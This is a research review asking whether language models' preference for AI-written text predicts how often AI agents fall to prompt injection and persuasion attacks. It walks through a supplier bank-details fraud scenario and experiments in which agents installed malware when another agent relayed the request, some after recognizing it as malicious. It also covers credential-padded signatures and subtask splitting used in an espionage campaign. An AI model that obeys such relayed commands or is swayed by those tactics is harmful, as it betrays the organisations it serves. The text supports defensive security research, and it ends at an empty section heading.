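# Experiments to test whether favoritism toward AI predicts how often AI agents are compromised

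## What is the hypothesis, and what terms does it need?

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which means they connect a model to a mailbox, file store or payment system and let it act. Language models tend to choose product descriptions written by a language model over those written by a person. Attackers can persuade agents to take harmful actions, and they sometimes use another language model to do the persuading. The hypothesis is that models that more strongly favor AI-written text or AI advisers will also give in to AI attackers more often.

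Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer has put an AI agent in charge of its accounts mailbox. The agent can read incoming mail, look up suppliers, change their records and send replies. It receives a message about one of the company's real suppliers. The message is polite and well organised, and it cites a real invoice. It says the supplier has moved banks and asks the agent to update the account number before Friday's payment run. A language model wrote the message for a thief. It may be signed with a human name, or it may openly claim to come from the supplier's "AI billing assistant". Does the AI authorship make the agent more likely to change the account number?

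### Agents, attacks and compromise

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent as a system in which the model does the planning. The model picks the next step, calls outside tools, and judges whether the result is good enough.

The agent on the accounts mailbox works for the manufacturer, which is its principal, and the thief is an outsider. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent in this position to a customer-service worker who can give refunds on an employer's behalf and keeps getting requests from strangers, some of whom are lying. Such an agent is a *defender agent*, meaning one that works for a legitimate principal and should refuse an attacker's requests. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) pits one language model against another in these roles, and the attacking model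 sees the defender's earlier replies before it tries again.

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email. It works because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and may mistake the material for instructions. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this attack "agent hijacking" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The simplest version is a plain command hidden in a page.

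A *persuasion attack* gives the agent reasons to comply or pressures it, using a con artist's tactics such as a false claim of authority or a deadline. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) separates this from injection because most agent benchmarks test obedience to harmful or planted instructions, while manipulation through ordinary dialogue exploits a different weakness. In practice the two can overlap. The bank-details email arrives in material the agent reads, as an injection does, but works by being plausible, and OpenAI describes the most effective real injections as increasingly of this kind. The hypothesis applies mostly to persuasion, because a bare command contains little prose for the agent to like and doesn't come from an adviser it might trust.

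The *compromise rate*, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of attack attempts in which the defender agent does what the attacker wants. In the mailbox case, an attempt succeeds when the account number changes. A friendly reply that promises to look into the matter does not count as a success, but an attempt still counts if the agent replies with suspicion and the number changes anyway. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark for email agents, likewise measures detection of a phishing message separately from compliance with it.

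### Three things that favoritism can mean

*AI-AI favoritism* is a language model's tendency to treat text or advice from AI systems better than equivalent text or advice from humans. Equivalence is hard to establish because the AI-written text may simply be clearer, in which case choosing it is good judgment. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) therefore have people make the same choices without knowing who wrote what, and count as bias only the amount by which the model's preference for AI-written text exceeds people's. If a model picks the AI-written advertisement in 80 of 100 pairs and people pick it in 55, the favoritism is 25 percentage points. This baseline assumes that any real sign of quality in the prose should sway human readers too, though a model might catch one that people miss.

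*Style preference* is favoritism that appears when the model isn't told who wrote a text and reacts only to how it is written. The model need not recognize the text as AI-written. Laurito and colleagues examine only the effect of the style, and neither assume nor test such recognition.

*Label preference* is favoritism that depends on whether identical text is labeled as written by an AI or by a human, so the wording cannot explain it. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) tests for it by showing judges literary passages with no labels, with true labels and with swapped labels. Because labels can be false, this report distinguishes the *actual author* of a message from the *stated author*, the one named to the defender agent. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varies the two independently by labeling each item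 both as the judging model's own work and as another model's, whichever model produced it.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compares peers labeled as AI or human with unlabeled peers, and notes that a model may already assume the unlabeled ones are human. No label may therefore not be a neutral baseline, and comparing "AI" with "no label" could in effect compare AI with human.

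*Own-model preference* is an extra preference for text from the same model, beyond any preference for AI text in general. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, gives it an exact form. Let $y_{ij}$ be the share of trials in which model $j$ chooses text by model $i$ over a human's text. Then

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is how attractive model $i$'s writing is to every chooser, $b_j$ is how far model $j$ leans toward AI text in general, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the own-model preference. If a model picks AI text over human text 70% of the time whichever model wrote it, it has a strong taste for AI text and a $\gamma$ of zero. For the thief this decides whether it pays to find out which model runs the mailbox.

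These three preferences can differ within the same model. For example, a model might favor AI-written prose when the source is unstated but rate the same prose lower when it is labeled as AI-written.

### The chain from authorship to harm

The hypothesis is that the defender agent reacts to signs of AI authorship in a message, that this reaction raises its trust in the message, and that the higher trust makes a harmful action more likely. "Trust" here refers to behavior. An agent trusts a message to the extent that it takes the claims in it as true without checking and treats the requests in it as legitimate. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) record something close to this for an agent that delegates work to other agents: which agent receives the task, which one checks it, whose advice the delegating agent adopts, and which one may make changes.

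The causal chain can fail at its first step if the agent detects no sign of AI authorship in the message, for example because the thief told the model to write like a hurried clerk. The agent may also be reacting to something that merely tends to accompany AI prose. Laurito and colleagues suggest that model-written text may benefit from lacking the traces of class, gender or nationality that human writing sometimes has. If so, a human con artist who wrote without those traces would get the same advantage, and it would be wrong to call the cause "AI authorship".

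The gap between reacting favorably to a text and trusting it is bigger than the word "favoritism" suggests. Most favoritism tests make a model choose between two texts, and nothing bad happens if it chooses wrongly. With the bank-details email, the agent has no human-written alternative to compare and must decide whether to act on a request. The email's credibility may also depend on facts unrelated to its prose. *ClawSafety* (2026), a set of tests for agents in workplace scenarios, includes a comparison that replaces colleagues' names with role titles while keeping the attack's content fixed. If an agent decides mainly by whether the sender matches a known contact, a pleasing style may add very little.

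The last link fails when a trusting agent cannot do the damage. OpenAI describes a safeguard that detects when an agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. The manufacturer could similarly require a phone call before any change of bank details, which would keep the money safe even if the agent were entirely convinced. Trust also makes no difference if the agent refuses every change of bank details or grants them all.

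Because the effects multiply along the chain, strong favoritism can produce a small difference in harm. Suppose an agent accepts 40% of messages without checking them, and AI style raises that share to 50%. If the agent acts on a fifth of the requests it has accepted and on none of the others, the compromise rate goes from 8% to 10%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, would require about 3,200 independent attacks from each kind of author.

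### Four rival accounts

The accounts make different predictions about the *authorship gap*, which is the compromise rate for attacks by an AI author minus the rate for matched attacks by a human author. "Author" can mean the actual or the stated author, so there are two gaps to measure. The accounts also differ over *general compliance*, a model's readiness to follow instructions in any message, whoever sent it.

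| Account | Gap by actual author, no author stated | Gap by stated author, identical text | Favoritism and compromise rate across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) AI style raises trust | Positive | About zero | Style preference and compromise by AI-written attacks rise together, even among equally compliant models |
| (b) A stated AI identity raises trust | About zero | Positive | Label preference and compromise by AI-labelled attacks rise together, even among equally compliant models |
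| (c) General compliance drives both | About zero | About zero | They rise together, but not among equally compliant models |
| (d) No link | About zero | About zero | Unrelated |
| (d) Reversed: AI labels cause distrust | No prediction | Negative | Models that mark down AI-labelled text most resist AI-labelled attacks best |

What Laurito and colleagues call a halo effect could explain the style account: reading model-written prose makes a model more favorable toward whatever the prose presents. If the effect extends to requests, the thief's email is more likely to work when a model writes it, even under a human name, and rewriting it in a clerk's plain English removes that advantage.

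On the label account, an agent favors a message because its sign-off names an AI, regardless of how the prose is written. Lupinacci and colleagues interpret models as treating fellow agents as inherently trustworthy, in a way that bypasses safeguards meant for dealings with humans. But a fellow agent's message usually also arrives through a different *channel*, meaning the position in which a message reaches an agent (the user's turn, a tool result, a retrieved document or a message from another agent). The agent may be deferring to the channel, regardless of who sent the message. A fair test therefore changes "AI billing assistant" to "Maria in billing" and keeps everything else the same.

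The main alternative explanation is probably general compliance, meaning that some models may do whatever the text in front of them urges. Such a model would pick the pushier advertisement, so it would score high on favoritism if AI-written advertisements happened to be pushier. It would also change the account number for a thief, whether the thief was a human or an AI. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tests this trait directly by having people who do not own an agent, including strangers its owner never mentioned, give it orders. NIST suggests that shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions may explain why certain attacks work on many models, in which case authorship would explain less.

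On the fourth account, a model's preferences among advertisements may be unrelated to its willingness to alter bank records, or the relation may be reversed. Haverals and Martin propose that models absorb the human prejudice against machine-made creative work during training. A model might extend that prejudice to requests from AIs, and an unknown AI that asks for a change of bank details warrants suspicion anyway.

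The style account and the distrust account can both be true of one model. The most dangerous message would then be AI-written prose signed by a human, which a sensible attacker would send anyway. If every AI-written attack in an experiment also carried an AI label, the two effects would work against each other, and the experiment might find no gap. Experiments therefore have to vary the actual author and the stated author independently.

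### Predicting compromise and causing it

A company choosing a model to handle its email needs to predict which models thieves can persuade, but it doesn't need to know why. If models with high favoritism scores are easier to persuade, the score is useful for screening, even if general compliance explains the whole relationship. But the company could also attack the candidate models directly and count the successes, and NIST recommends comparative security testing for this purpose. A favoritism test is therefore worth having only if it costs less than direct testing or predicts how models will respond to attacks that nobody has tried yet.

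A developer who wants to fix the model needs to know whether favoritism causes compromises, because training it away lowers the compromise rate only if it causes some of them. If general compliance causes both, that training would make the model even-handed about advertisements but would not stop it from changing the account number.

Favoritism can also cause compromises without predicting which models are compromised more often. If every model on the market had the same strong style preference, and it raised each model's compromise rate by five percentage points, the preference would cause harm but would not help tell the models apart, because it would not vary between them. A lack of correlation across models therefore does not rule out favoritism as a cause.

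Randomly assigning AI or human authorship to attacks can show whether a message's author changes what a given defender agent does, but it does not by itself show that the agent's measured favoritism is the reason. Testing that requires changing the favoritism inside the model while leaving its general compliance the same, then checking whether the gap between its responses to AI-authored and human-authored attacks changes.

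Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that measured both favoritism toward AI over humans and compromise rate in the same AI models. The closest is the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, which can change a subordinate agent's displayed identity without changing the underlying model, and records whether the run ends in harm. But all the subordinates are AI systems, and their labels distinguish them by model, price tier or model family.

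## How is favoritism toward AI measured, and do the measures agree?

Testing the hypothesis requires a favoritism score for each model, but the different ways of measuring favoritism give conflicting results. Models that aren't told who wrote each text often pick the AI-written one, sometimes by a very wide margin. When models are told, the results range from slightly more trust in AI to a heavy penalty against it.

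### Choosing between two descriptions

The best-known measurement of style preference is an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in PNAS in July 2025. They adapted a design from research on job discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Their version omits the names and varies only the prose.

The test items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each had a human-written description: the shop's listing, the paper's abstract or a plot summary from Wikipedia. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote competing descriptions of the same items.

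It is difficult to change the prose without changing the content. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human listing to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the writing model received the whole paper without its abstract, along with a word limit, because its abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long as the human ones. The match is loosest for films, because the writing model received only a title and a year and had to supply the plot from memory.

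The same five models then made the choices. In the product test, Laurito and colleagues told the model that a client wanted a decision and that it had to pick one item even if the two were more or less identical. In the other tests, it picked a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. The researchers ran each pair twice, reversing the order the second time. A preference for AI prose looks like a mistake here because the model was asked to choose between the items, not to judge the writing about them.

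Thirteen research assistants provided the human baseline, with six judging each set of items. Each pair they saw included a description written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They did not know which description came from a machine, and they could say they had no preference.

| Item | AI writer | Models choosing the AI-described item | People choosing it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 |
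| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The product result is very large, with all five models choosing the product with GPT-4's description between 77% and 95% of the time. For papers and films, the models favored AI-written text only modestly more than people did, and the difference disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote about the films. Anyone who reports a model's favoritism score therefore has to say what the model was choosing and which AI did the writing. None of the three tasks closely resembles handling an accounts mailbox.

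The human baseline is uncertain because it comes from only six people per dataset, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of the work preliminary. People also picked the AI-described product well under half the time, so part of the 53-point difference comes from people disliking GPT-4's sales copy. The models' preference is 39 points when measured from an even split. These problems hardly matter for comparing models with each other, because subtracting the same human figure from every model's score doesn't change their order.

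PNAS later published a critical letter and a reply. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, pointed out that nobody had told the models who wrote each text, so they may have responded to surface regularities that current models favor, without identifying the author as an AI. Yu added that human text, especially by amateurs, may be less polished, in which case some of the preference is justified.

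In *Reply to Yu et al.*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) respond that shops often hire professionals to write their listings, that scientists write abstracts with great care, and that their human baseline already accounts for polish. They mostly concede the point about identity. They accept that the result may be only a halo effect of AI style, but they consider that just as defective and harmful to people.

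Yu's remaining suggestion was that the models' preferences might reflect efficient communication rather than prejudice. Kulveit and colleagues replied that prose which works better only on AI readers is the risk they set out to study. Their reply is more convincing for the hypothesis about attacks, because an attacker can exploit an agent's preference for an email whether or not the agent has good reasons for it.

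### How position distorts the score

A more mundane problem is that models often pick whichever item comes first. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 73% of the product comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders stops this habit from helping either side, but the habit still dilutes the score. Laurito and colleagues give an example. Suppose a model takes the first item 80% of the time whatever it contains, and in the remaining 20% picks the AI text nine times in ten. Its measured preference is

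$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 58\%,$$

although the figure is 90% whenever the content decides.

Żatuchin measured the dilution in 27 runs whose public data record which position the model chose. In the median run, the order of the texts decided 40% of the items. Some models favored the second text instead of the first. GPT-3.5 chose it about nine times in ten when judging GPT-4's film summaries. Excluding the items that order decided changed a run's score by 14.5 points on average and by 42 points at most.

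Unclear answers add more noise. In one of the film comparisons, GPT-3.5 gave 22, 94 and 142 invalid answers in three runs, and its preference for the AI text was 54%, 66% and 70%. Most repeated runs agreed much more closely, typically to within about a percentage point.

The dilution is a serious problem for ranking models, because a model with a strong preference for AI prose and a strong tendency to choose the first item can get the same score as a model with a weak preference and no such tendency. Żatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial so that analysts can model this tendency directly.

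### A shared taste or a taste for one's own text?

The same five models serve as writers and choosers, so the results for each set of items form a five-by-five grid, with each model's judgments of its own text on the diagonal. This lets Żatuchin estimate $\gamma$, the own-model preference, separately from the general preference for AI text. In a complete grid, the estimate is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the other cells.

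On products the diagonal averages 78.8% and the rest 77.5%, so $\gamma$ is +0.013. It is −0.010 for papers and +0.054 for films. Pooling all three gives +0.019, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. To test whether the pooled premium of 1.9 points could be luck, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as "self" for each writer, in all 120 possible ways. Seventeen of these produced a premium at least as large, so p = 0.14. The pooled test had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of five points, so a premium of that size is very unlikely for these models, but the test could easily have missed one of two or three points.

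Counting every trial as an independent observation would have made the evidence look overwhelming (z = 3.9). But the cells of the grid vary about four times as much as chance in individual trials would predict, so the number of models limits such a study more than the number of trials does. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this a competing interest. The calculation uses public data and is easy to repeat.

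An older result seems to contradict this one. In 2024 Tan and colleagues gave four models a question with two passages, one from a search engine and one written by a model. The same calculation applied to their figures gives a premium of +0.148 (p = 0.042). Żatuchin argues persuasively that a passage a model writes to answer a question contains the model's own belief about the answer, so a model that later prefers the passage may only be agreeing with itself. A description of a kettle contains no such belief. The models in Tan's study also favored passages by another model from the same developer almost as much as their own.

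If the shared taste carries over to persuasion, the thief doesn't need to know which model reads the company's mail, because a capable writing model should do about equally well against all of them. The choice of writing model does matter, since the choosers picked products with GPT-3.5's descriptions only 55% to 76% of the time, well below GPT-4's range.

### Do newer models show the same preference?

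All five models came out in 2024 or earlier. A short search in early December 2026 turned up no rerun of the experiment on 2026 models, so the newer evidence comes from studies with other designs.

In the closest study, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common, had several models write their own versions, and tested whether each model favored its version over the original. For the larger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, their measure of bias stayed above 65% after they controlled for content quality, and for GPT-4o it exceeded 80%.

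This comparison mixes a preference for AI style with a preference for the judge's own text, since the judge model always wrote the AI résumé. Xu and colleagues also compared models' résumés with each other, which helps to separate the two. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent preference for their own text over another model's, so their bias against the human originals is probably a general preference for AI prose. DeepSeek-V3 did favor its own text, strongly over Llama's and more mildly over GPT-4o's. Żatuchin cites work by Wu and colleagues in which 79% to 84% of the rules that predict which web pages Gemini, GPT and Claude prefer to use are common to all three, which also suggests that models mostly share the same preferences.

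Scientific peer review shows how such results can mislead. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. In head-to-head comparisons, the AI-written paper won 66% of the time and the human-written paper 26%. These figures can't isolate the effect of style, because the papers differed in their ideas as well as their prose.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from machine-learning conferences, using vocabulary to estimate which papers and reviews a language model had helped to write. At one conference, where ratings average about 5, AI-assisted reviews gave human-written papers 0.25 points more than purely human reviews did, and gave AI-assisted papers 0.63 points more. The 0.38-point difference looks like favoritism, and it remained after adjusting for subject area.

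The apparent favoritism of AI-assisted reviews toward AI-assisted papers disappeared after adjusting for paper quality. AI-assisted reviews were more lenient toward all weak papers, and AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak ones. The reviewers were people using AI tools, so the study is weak evidence about how strongly any model itself prefers AI-written work. But the general-compliance account predicts the same mistake in research on attacks. A lenient judge appears to favor whichever group contains more of the cases that a strict judge would reject. An agent that approves nearly everything would seem partial to AI authors if the AI-written requests in the test were more doubtful than the others.

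The best evidence against a universal style preference comes from Haverals and Martin, who tested 13 models in the spring of 2025. They used *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one trivial story about a bus ride in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 attempt 30 of those styles, then asked the models and people whether Queneau's passage or GPT-4's matched the style better. Without labels, the models picked GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time and people picked it 55.3% of the time. Laurito and colleagues define bias as the models' figure minus the human figure, which here gives a bias of about six points against AI text.

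These models, however, were judging the writing itself, using a given criterion and comparing it with a famous author's work. The models choosing products were comparing two functionally identical items that differed in almost nothing but the prose. Perhaps style matters most when a model has little else to go on. If so, it should matter less in an email that cites an invoice the agent can look up.

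### Reacting to style or recognizing an author?

A test of style preference doesn't state who wrote each text, but the model may still recognize whether the author is a person or an AI. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the most capable models can now do this from a single text. For such models, an unlabeled test could measure attitudes to AI authors as well as reactions to the prose, and the mixture might change between model generations as recognition improves.

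However, a model can prefer a style without recognizing who wrote the text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces the preference for AI text in search-ranking models to their training examples, where certain surface features correlate with relevance to the query. The models learn to rank texts with those features higher, and AI-written text has more of them. Żatuchin cites Wataoka and colleagues, who found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. On either explanation, the preference would be a by-product of training.

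### What happens when the author is named

Label preference ought to be easier to measure, because the text can stay exactly the same. The results are less consistent all the same.

Soffer and colleagues found a small lean toward AI. They tested 12 models that anyone can download, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered the questions alone. It then saw the ones it got right again, this time with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. These participants' answers were scripted, so they didn't vary with the participants' labels. The researchers measured how often the model switched from its correct answer to the wrong one.

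The model abandoned a correct answer in 13.3% of trials when the participants who disagreed with it were unlabeled. The rate rose to 17.4% when they were labeled "AI assistants", a statistically significant increase, and fell to 11.8% when they were labeled "human participants", a decrease that was not significant. The gap between the two labels is 5.6 points. Of the favoritism tests described here, this one comes closest to persuasion, because the model gives up a correct answer depending on who disagrees with it.

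Another condition in the same experiment makes it harder to interpret the result as trust in AI. Soffer and colleagues told the models that they belonged to Group Blue and that the other participants were Blue or Green, labels with no other meaning. Wrong answers from Blue peers persuaded the models 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for Green peers. That gap is more than twice the one between AI and human labels. The prompt in the AI condition likewise told the model that it was an AI assistant and that some participants were AI assistants "like you". Much of the effect may come from the words "like you". An "AI billing assistant" might have less influence on an agent that hasn't just been reminded that it is an AI.

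Labels that vouched for the participants had a much stronger effect than labels that identified them as AI or human. Models followed wrong AI peers 19.6% of the time when the peers carried a safety credential, such as "safety-aligned system", and 6.2% of the time when they didn't. An attacker can easily add such a credential to a signature.

All these figures come from models that had to answer immediately. When Soffer and colleagues asked the models to explain their reasoning first, conformity to unlabeled peers halved to 6.7%, and the effect of AI and human labels was no longer significant. An agent that plans its steps in writing is more like the models that explained their reasoning, so 5.6 points is probably too high an estimate for it.

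"Human participant" is also a vague description. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) varied the kind of human. They gave four models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1, yes-or-no questions from three datasets. A line at the end of the prompt reported that a group of experts, friends or language models had all given a certain answer. The reported answer was correct in a random half of cases.

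On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading-comprehension questions, the models followed nine wrong experts in 36.5% of cases and nine wrong language models in 16.0%. The other two datasets showed similar gaps. Friends had about the same influence as language models, within two points on every dataset. Both BoolQ figures overstate the influence of the advice, because following bad advice on a yes-or-no question looks the same as making an ordinary mistake. The models got 10% to 12% of these questions wrong with no advice, so nine wrong language models added roughly five points to the error rate and nine wrong experts added about 25.

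In a second experiment, the same four models saw one human and one language model disagree. They seldom changed their original answer (in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the questions and the human). When they did, they moved to the human's side 81% to 95% of the time if the prompt described the human as an expert, but only 28% to 40% of the time if it described the human as a friend. Because the description of the human affects which side the models take, a test that replaces "AI billing assistant" with "Maria in billing" could give a different result if Maria were the chief accountant.

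The largest effect is a bias against AI. When Haverals and Martin labeled the Queneau passages truthfully, the 13 models chose GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that GPT-4's passage appeared to be the human one, the models chose it 64.1% of the time. The headline figure is the 34.3-point difference between these rates, which compares having both labels against a passage with having both in its favor. Compared with no labels, the true labels lowered the rate for GPT-4's passages by 19.6 points. People showed the same tendency, with a difference of 13.7 points between the true and swapped labels.

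All 13 models showed the effect. It persisted when the labels were simply "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so a famous author's name doesn't fully explain it. It also persisted when the AI was described as "award-winning". The effect could even outweigh an easily checked rule. One exercise bans the letter *e*, but GPT-4's version contained nine. The models chose that version in 29% of runs when it was correctly labeled and in 64% when it was labeled as human work.

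In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) found a preference for human labels in a more practical task than judging literature. Three older models answered questions from a set of search results and cited the documents they had used. In one version, an AI had written the relevant document and people had written the irrelevant ones. With true labels, 59.7% of GPT-4's citations pointed to the relevant document. When the labels were swapped, so that the relevant document was labeled as human-written, 65.9% did. For a small Mistral model, the share rose from 42.1% to 52.7%. An agent makes a similar choice when it decides which retrieved document to rely on.

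In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) found that author labels hardly affected models' judgments. They asked 505 people and three recent models to rate the logic of news comments, some of which contained fallacies. The labels did mislead people, who rated fallacious comments 3.35 on a five-point scale when the stated author was human and 2.53 when it was an AI. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, no two labels produced significantly different ratings. Ratings varied far more between models than between labels, with GPT-5.2 giving the fallacious comments an average of 2.68 and Claude 2.19.

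It is unclear why this result differs so much from the Queneau one. It may be because the models were newer, they rated comments one at a time instead of in pairs, and the question had something close to a right answer. But the task that banned the letter *e* also had a right answer, so having one can't be the whole explanation.

Favoritism can also depend on which AI a text is attributed to. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rate each other's blog posts under true and false names. The name "Claude" raised a post's scores and the name "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written it. According to Żatuchin's summary of work by Chae and colleagues, telling a judge that a text is its own is enough to shift the score. Agents may therefore respond differently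 to an attack signed "AI assistant" than to one signed with a well-known brand.

### Liking the prose and discounting the label

A model can prefer AI-written text and still choose it less often when it is labeled as AI-written. The result from Abolghasemi and colleagues therefore doesn't really compete with the finding that models prefer AI-written content, though they present it as a competing hypothesis. The science-fiction exercise in the Queneau study illustrates both reactions. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 30 of 38 runs (79%). They chose the same text in 18 of 39 runs (46%) with true labels and in 33 of 39 (85%) with the labels swapped.

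Some arithmetic separates the two reactions. Express each share $p$ as log-odds, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is zero when the model is evenly split. Let $s$ be the pull of the AI-written prose and $h$ the advantage of carrying the human label while the other text carries the AI one. With true labels that advantage belongs to the human text, and with swapped labels it belongs to the AI text:

$$L_{\text{true}} = s - h, \qquad L_{\text{swapped}} = s + h$$

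Haverals and Martin ran a larger experiment in which 14 models compared passages written by each of the 14 with Queneau's. The models chose the AI-written passage 39.9% of the time under true labels and 65.7% under swapped ones, or −0.41 and +0.65 in log-odds. Solving the equations gives $s = 0.12$ and $h = 0.53$. If the two effects add, only $s$ should remain when there are no labels, and the models should choose the AI-written passage 53% of the time. They chose it 54.5% of the time. On average, these models slightly favored AI prose, but they favored the human label more than four times as strongly.

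The preference for AI prose and the reaction to an AI label probably have different origins. The first could come from regularities in training data unrelated to authorship. The second more likely comes from what people have written about AI, and their opinions vary with the role AI plays. A reader who dismisses a machine's poem may still accept its answer to a chemistry question. That would explain why models favor the AI label on some tasks and disfavor it on others. Both reactions are distinct from a favorable view of AI as a topic. For example, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models tend to predict salaries about 10% higher when a job has an AI-related title.

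A researcher can easily miss a real connection between "AI favoritism" and compromise by not separating favoritism toward AI style from favoritism toward the AI label. Suppose a test has models choose between AI and human texts with truthful labels. A model that strongly favors AI style but is equally biased against the AI label ($s = 1$, $h = 1$) picks the AI text half the time, and so does a model unaffected by either. The two models get the same favoritism score. But if favoring AI style makes agents easier to persuade, a thief's AI-written email under a human name is much more dangerous to the first model than to the second.

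## What do attacks passed between agents already show?

Studies of attacks passed from one agent to another measure harm, which the favoritism experiments do not. But when these studies used an AI sender, they usually changed something else too, such as the agent's job, the channel or the reward for complying. They therefore usually can't prove that agents trust other agents too much, though people often read them that way.

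### Malware at another agent's request

In mid-2025, Lupinacci and colleagues tried to make agents built on 18 models install malware through a computer's terminal. They delivered the request by three routes. On the direct route, it was in the user's prompt. On the document route, a well-meaning user asked an ordinary question, and the agent found the request in a document it looked up to answer it. On the peer route, the agent that read the document had no terminal access, so it passed the request to a second agent that did.

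| | Direct | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that installed the malware at least once | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| Where the request came from | The user | A retrieved document | Another agent |
| Job of the agent with the terminal | Serve the user | Answer the user's questions | Carry out the other agent's instructions |
| Text meant to pressure or mislead the agent | Yes | Yes | No |

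Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B refused to install malware when the request came through a document, and Llama 4 refused both direct requests and requests through a document. All three installed it when another agent passed on the request. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude from this that models inherently trust other agents.

The 100% is the share of models counted as vulnerable, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The researchers tried six versions of the request up to three times each, and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. An agent that gives in to 15% of attempts has a $1 - 0.85^{18} \approx 95\%$ chance of giving in at least once in 18 independent attempts, so it would usually get the same result as an agent that gives in every time.

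By this count, the peer and direct routes differ by one model, and the peer and document routes differ by three. Even if the route made no difference, three models that changed would all change in the same direction by chance one time in four.

The success rates for individual versions of the request are more informative. The most successful version worked 85.2% of the time across the three routes and 100% of the time on the peer route, so it must have averaged about 78% on the other two. That 22-point gap probably reflects a real difference between the peer route and the others, but the cause needn't be that the sender was an AI.

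### What else changed with the sender

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that only trust between agents can explain the difference, because they built the agents the same way throughout. But the agent with the terminal had a different job on the peer route, where its only responsibility was to carry out the calling agent's instructions and return the output. The experiment had no condition in which a person gave those instructions, so it can't distinguish an agent that trusts AI from one that obeys whoever assigns its work.

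The calling agent also changed the wording, dropping the text meant to pressure or mislead the model and forwarding only the command. Lupinacci and colleagues take this as a sign of deep trust, since the second agent needed no persuading. But the models that refused on the other routes did so because they recognized the request as malicious, and the manipulative text may have helped them recognize it. A bare technical command from the usual source gives a model much less reason to be suspicious.

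The second agent also never saw the document, so it couldn't know that the command came from a stranger. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real attack that worked by hiding context like this. A hacking group called GTG-1002 had Anthropic's model Claude split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and hand them to other Claude agents. An agent doesn't need special trust in AI to do a task that looks harmless, and it would probably do the same task for a person.

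Lupinacci and colleagues also retested three of the models with a tool meant only for checking network connections. The direct and document routes still worked on all three, but the peer route worked on none, because the second agent picked out the address it needed and ignored the rest. With a more flexible tool, the peer route worked on all three again. The peer route's success therefore depends heavily on the tool and the wording, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models trust other agents unconditionally.

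The researchers describe the underlying flaw as models treating having a tool as permission to use it. On the direct route, five models installed the malware even though they recognized it as malicious. That looks more like general compliance than trust in AI.

The security problem is serious whatever the explanation. The manufacturer would be unwise to set up a payments agent that does whatever the mailbox agent tells it, even if neither agent favored AI.

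### Help in exchange for information

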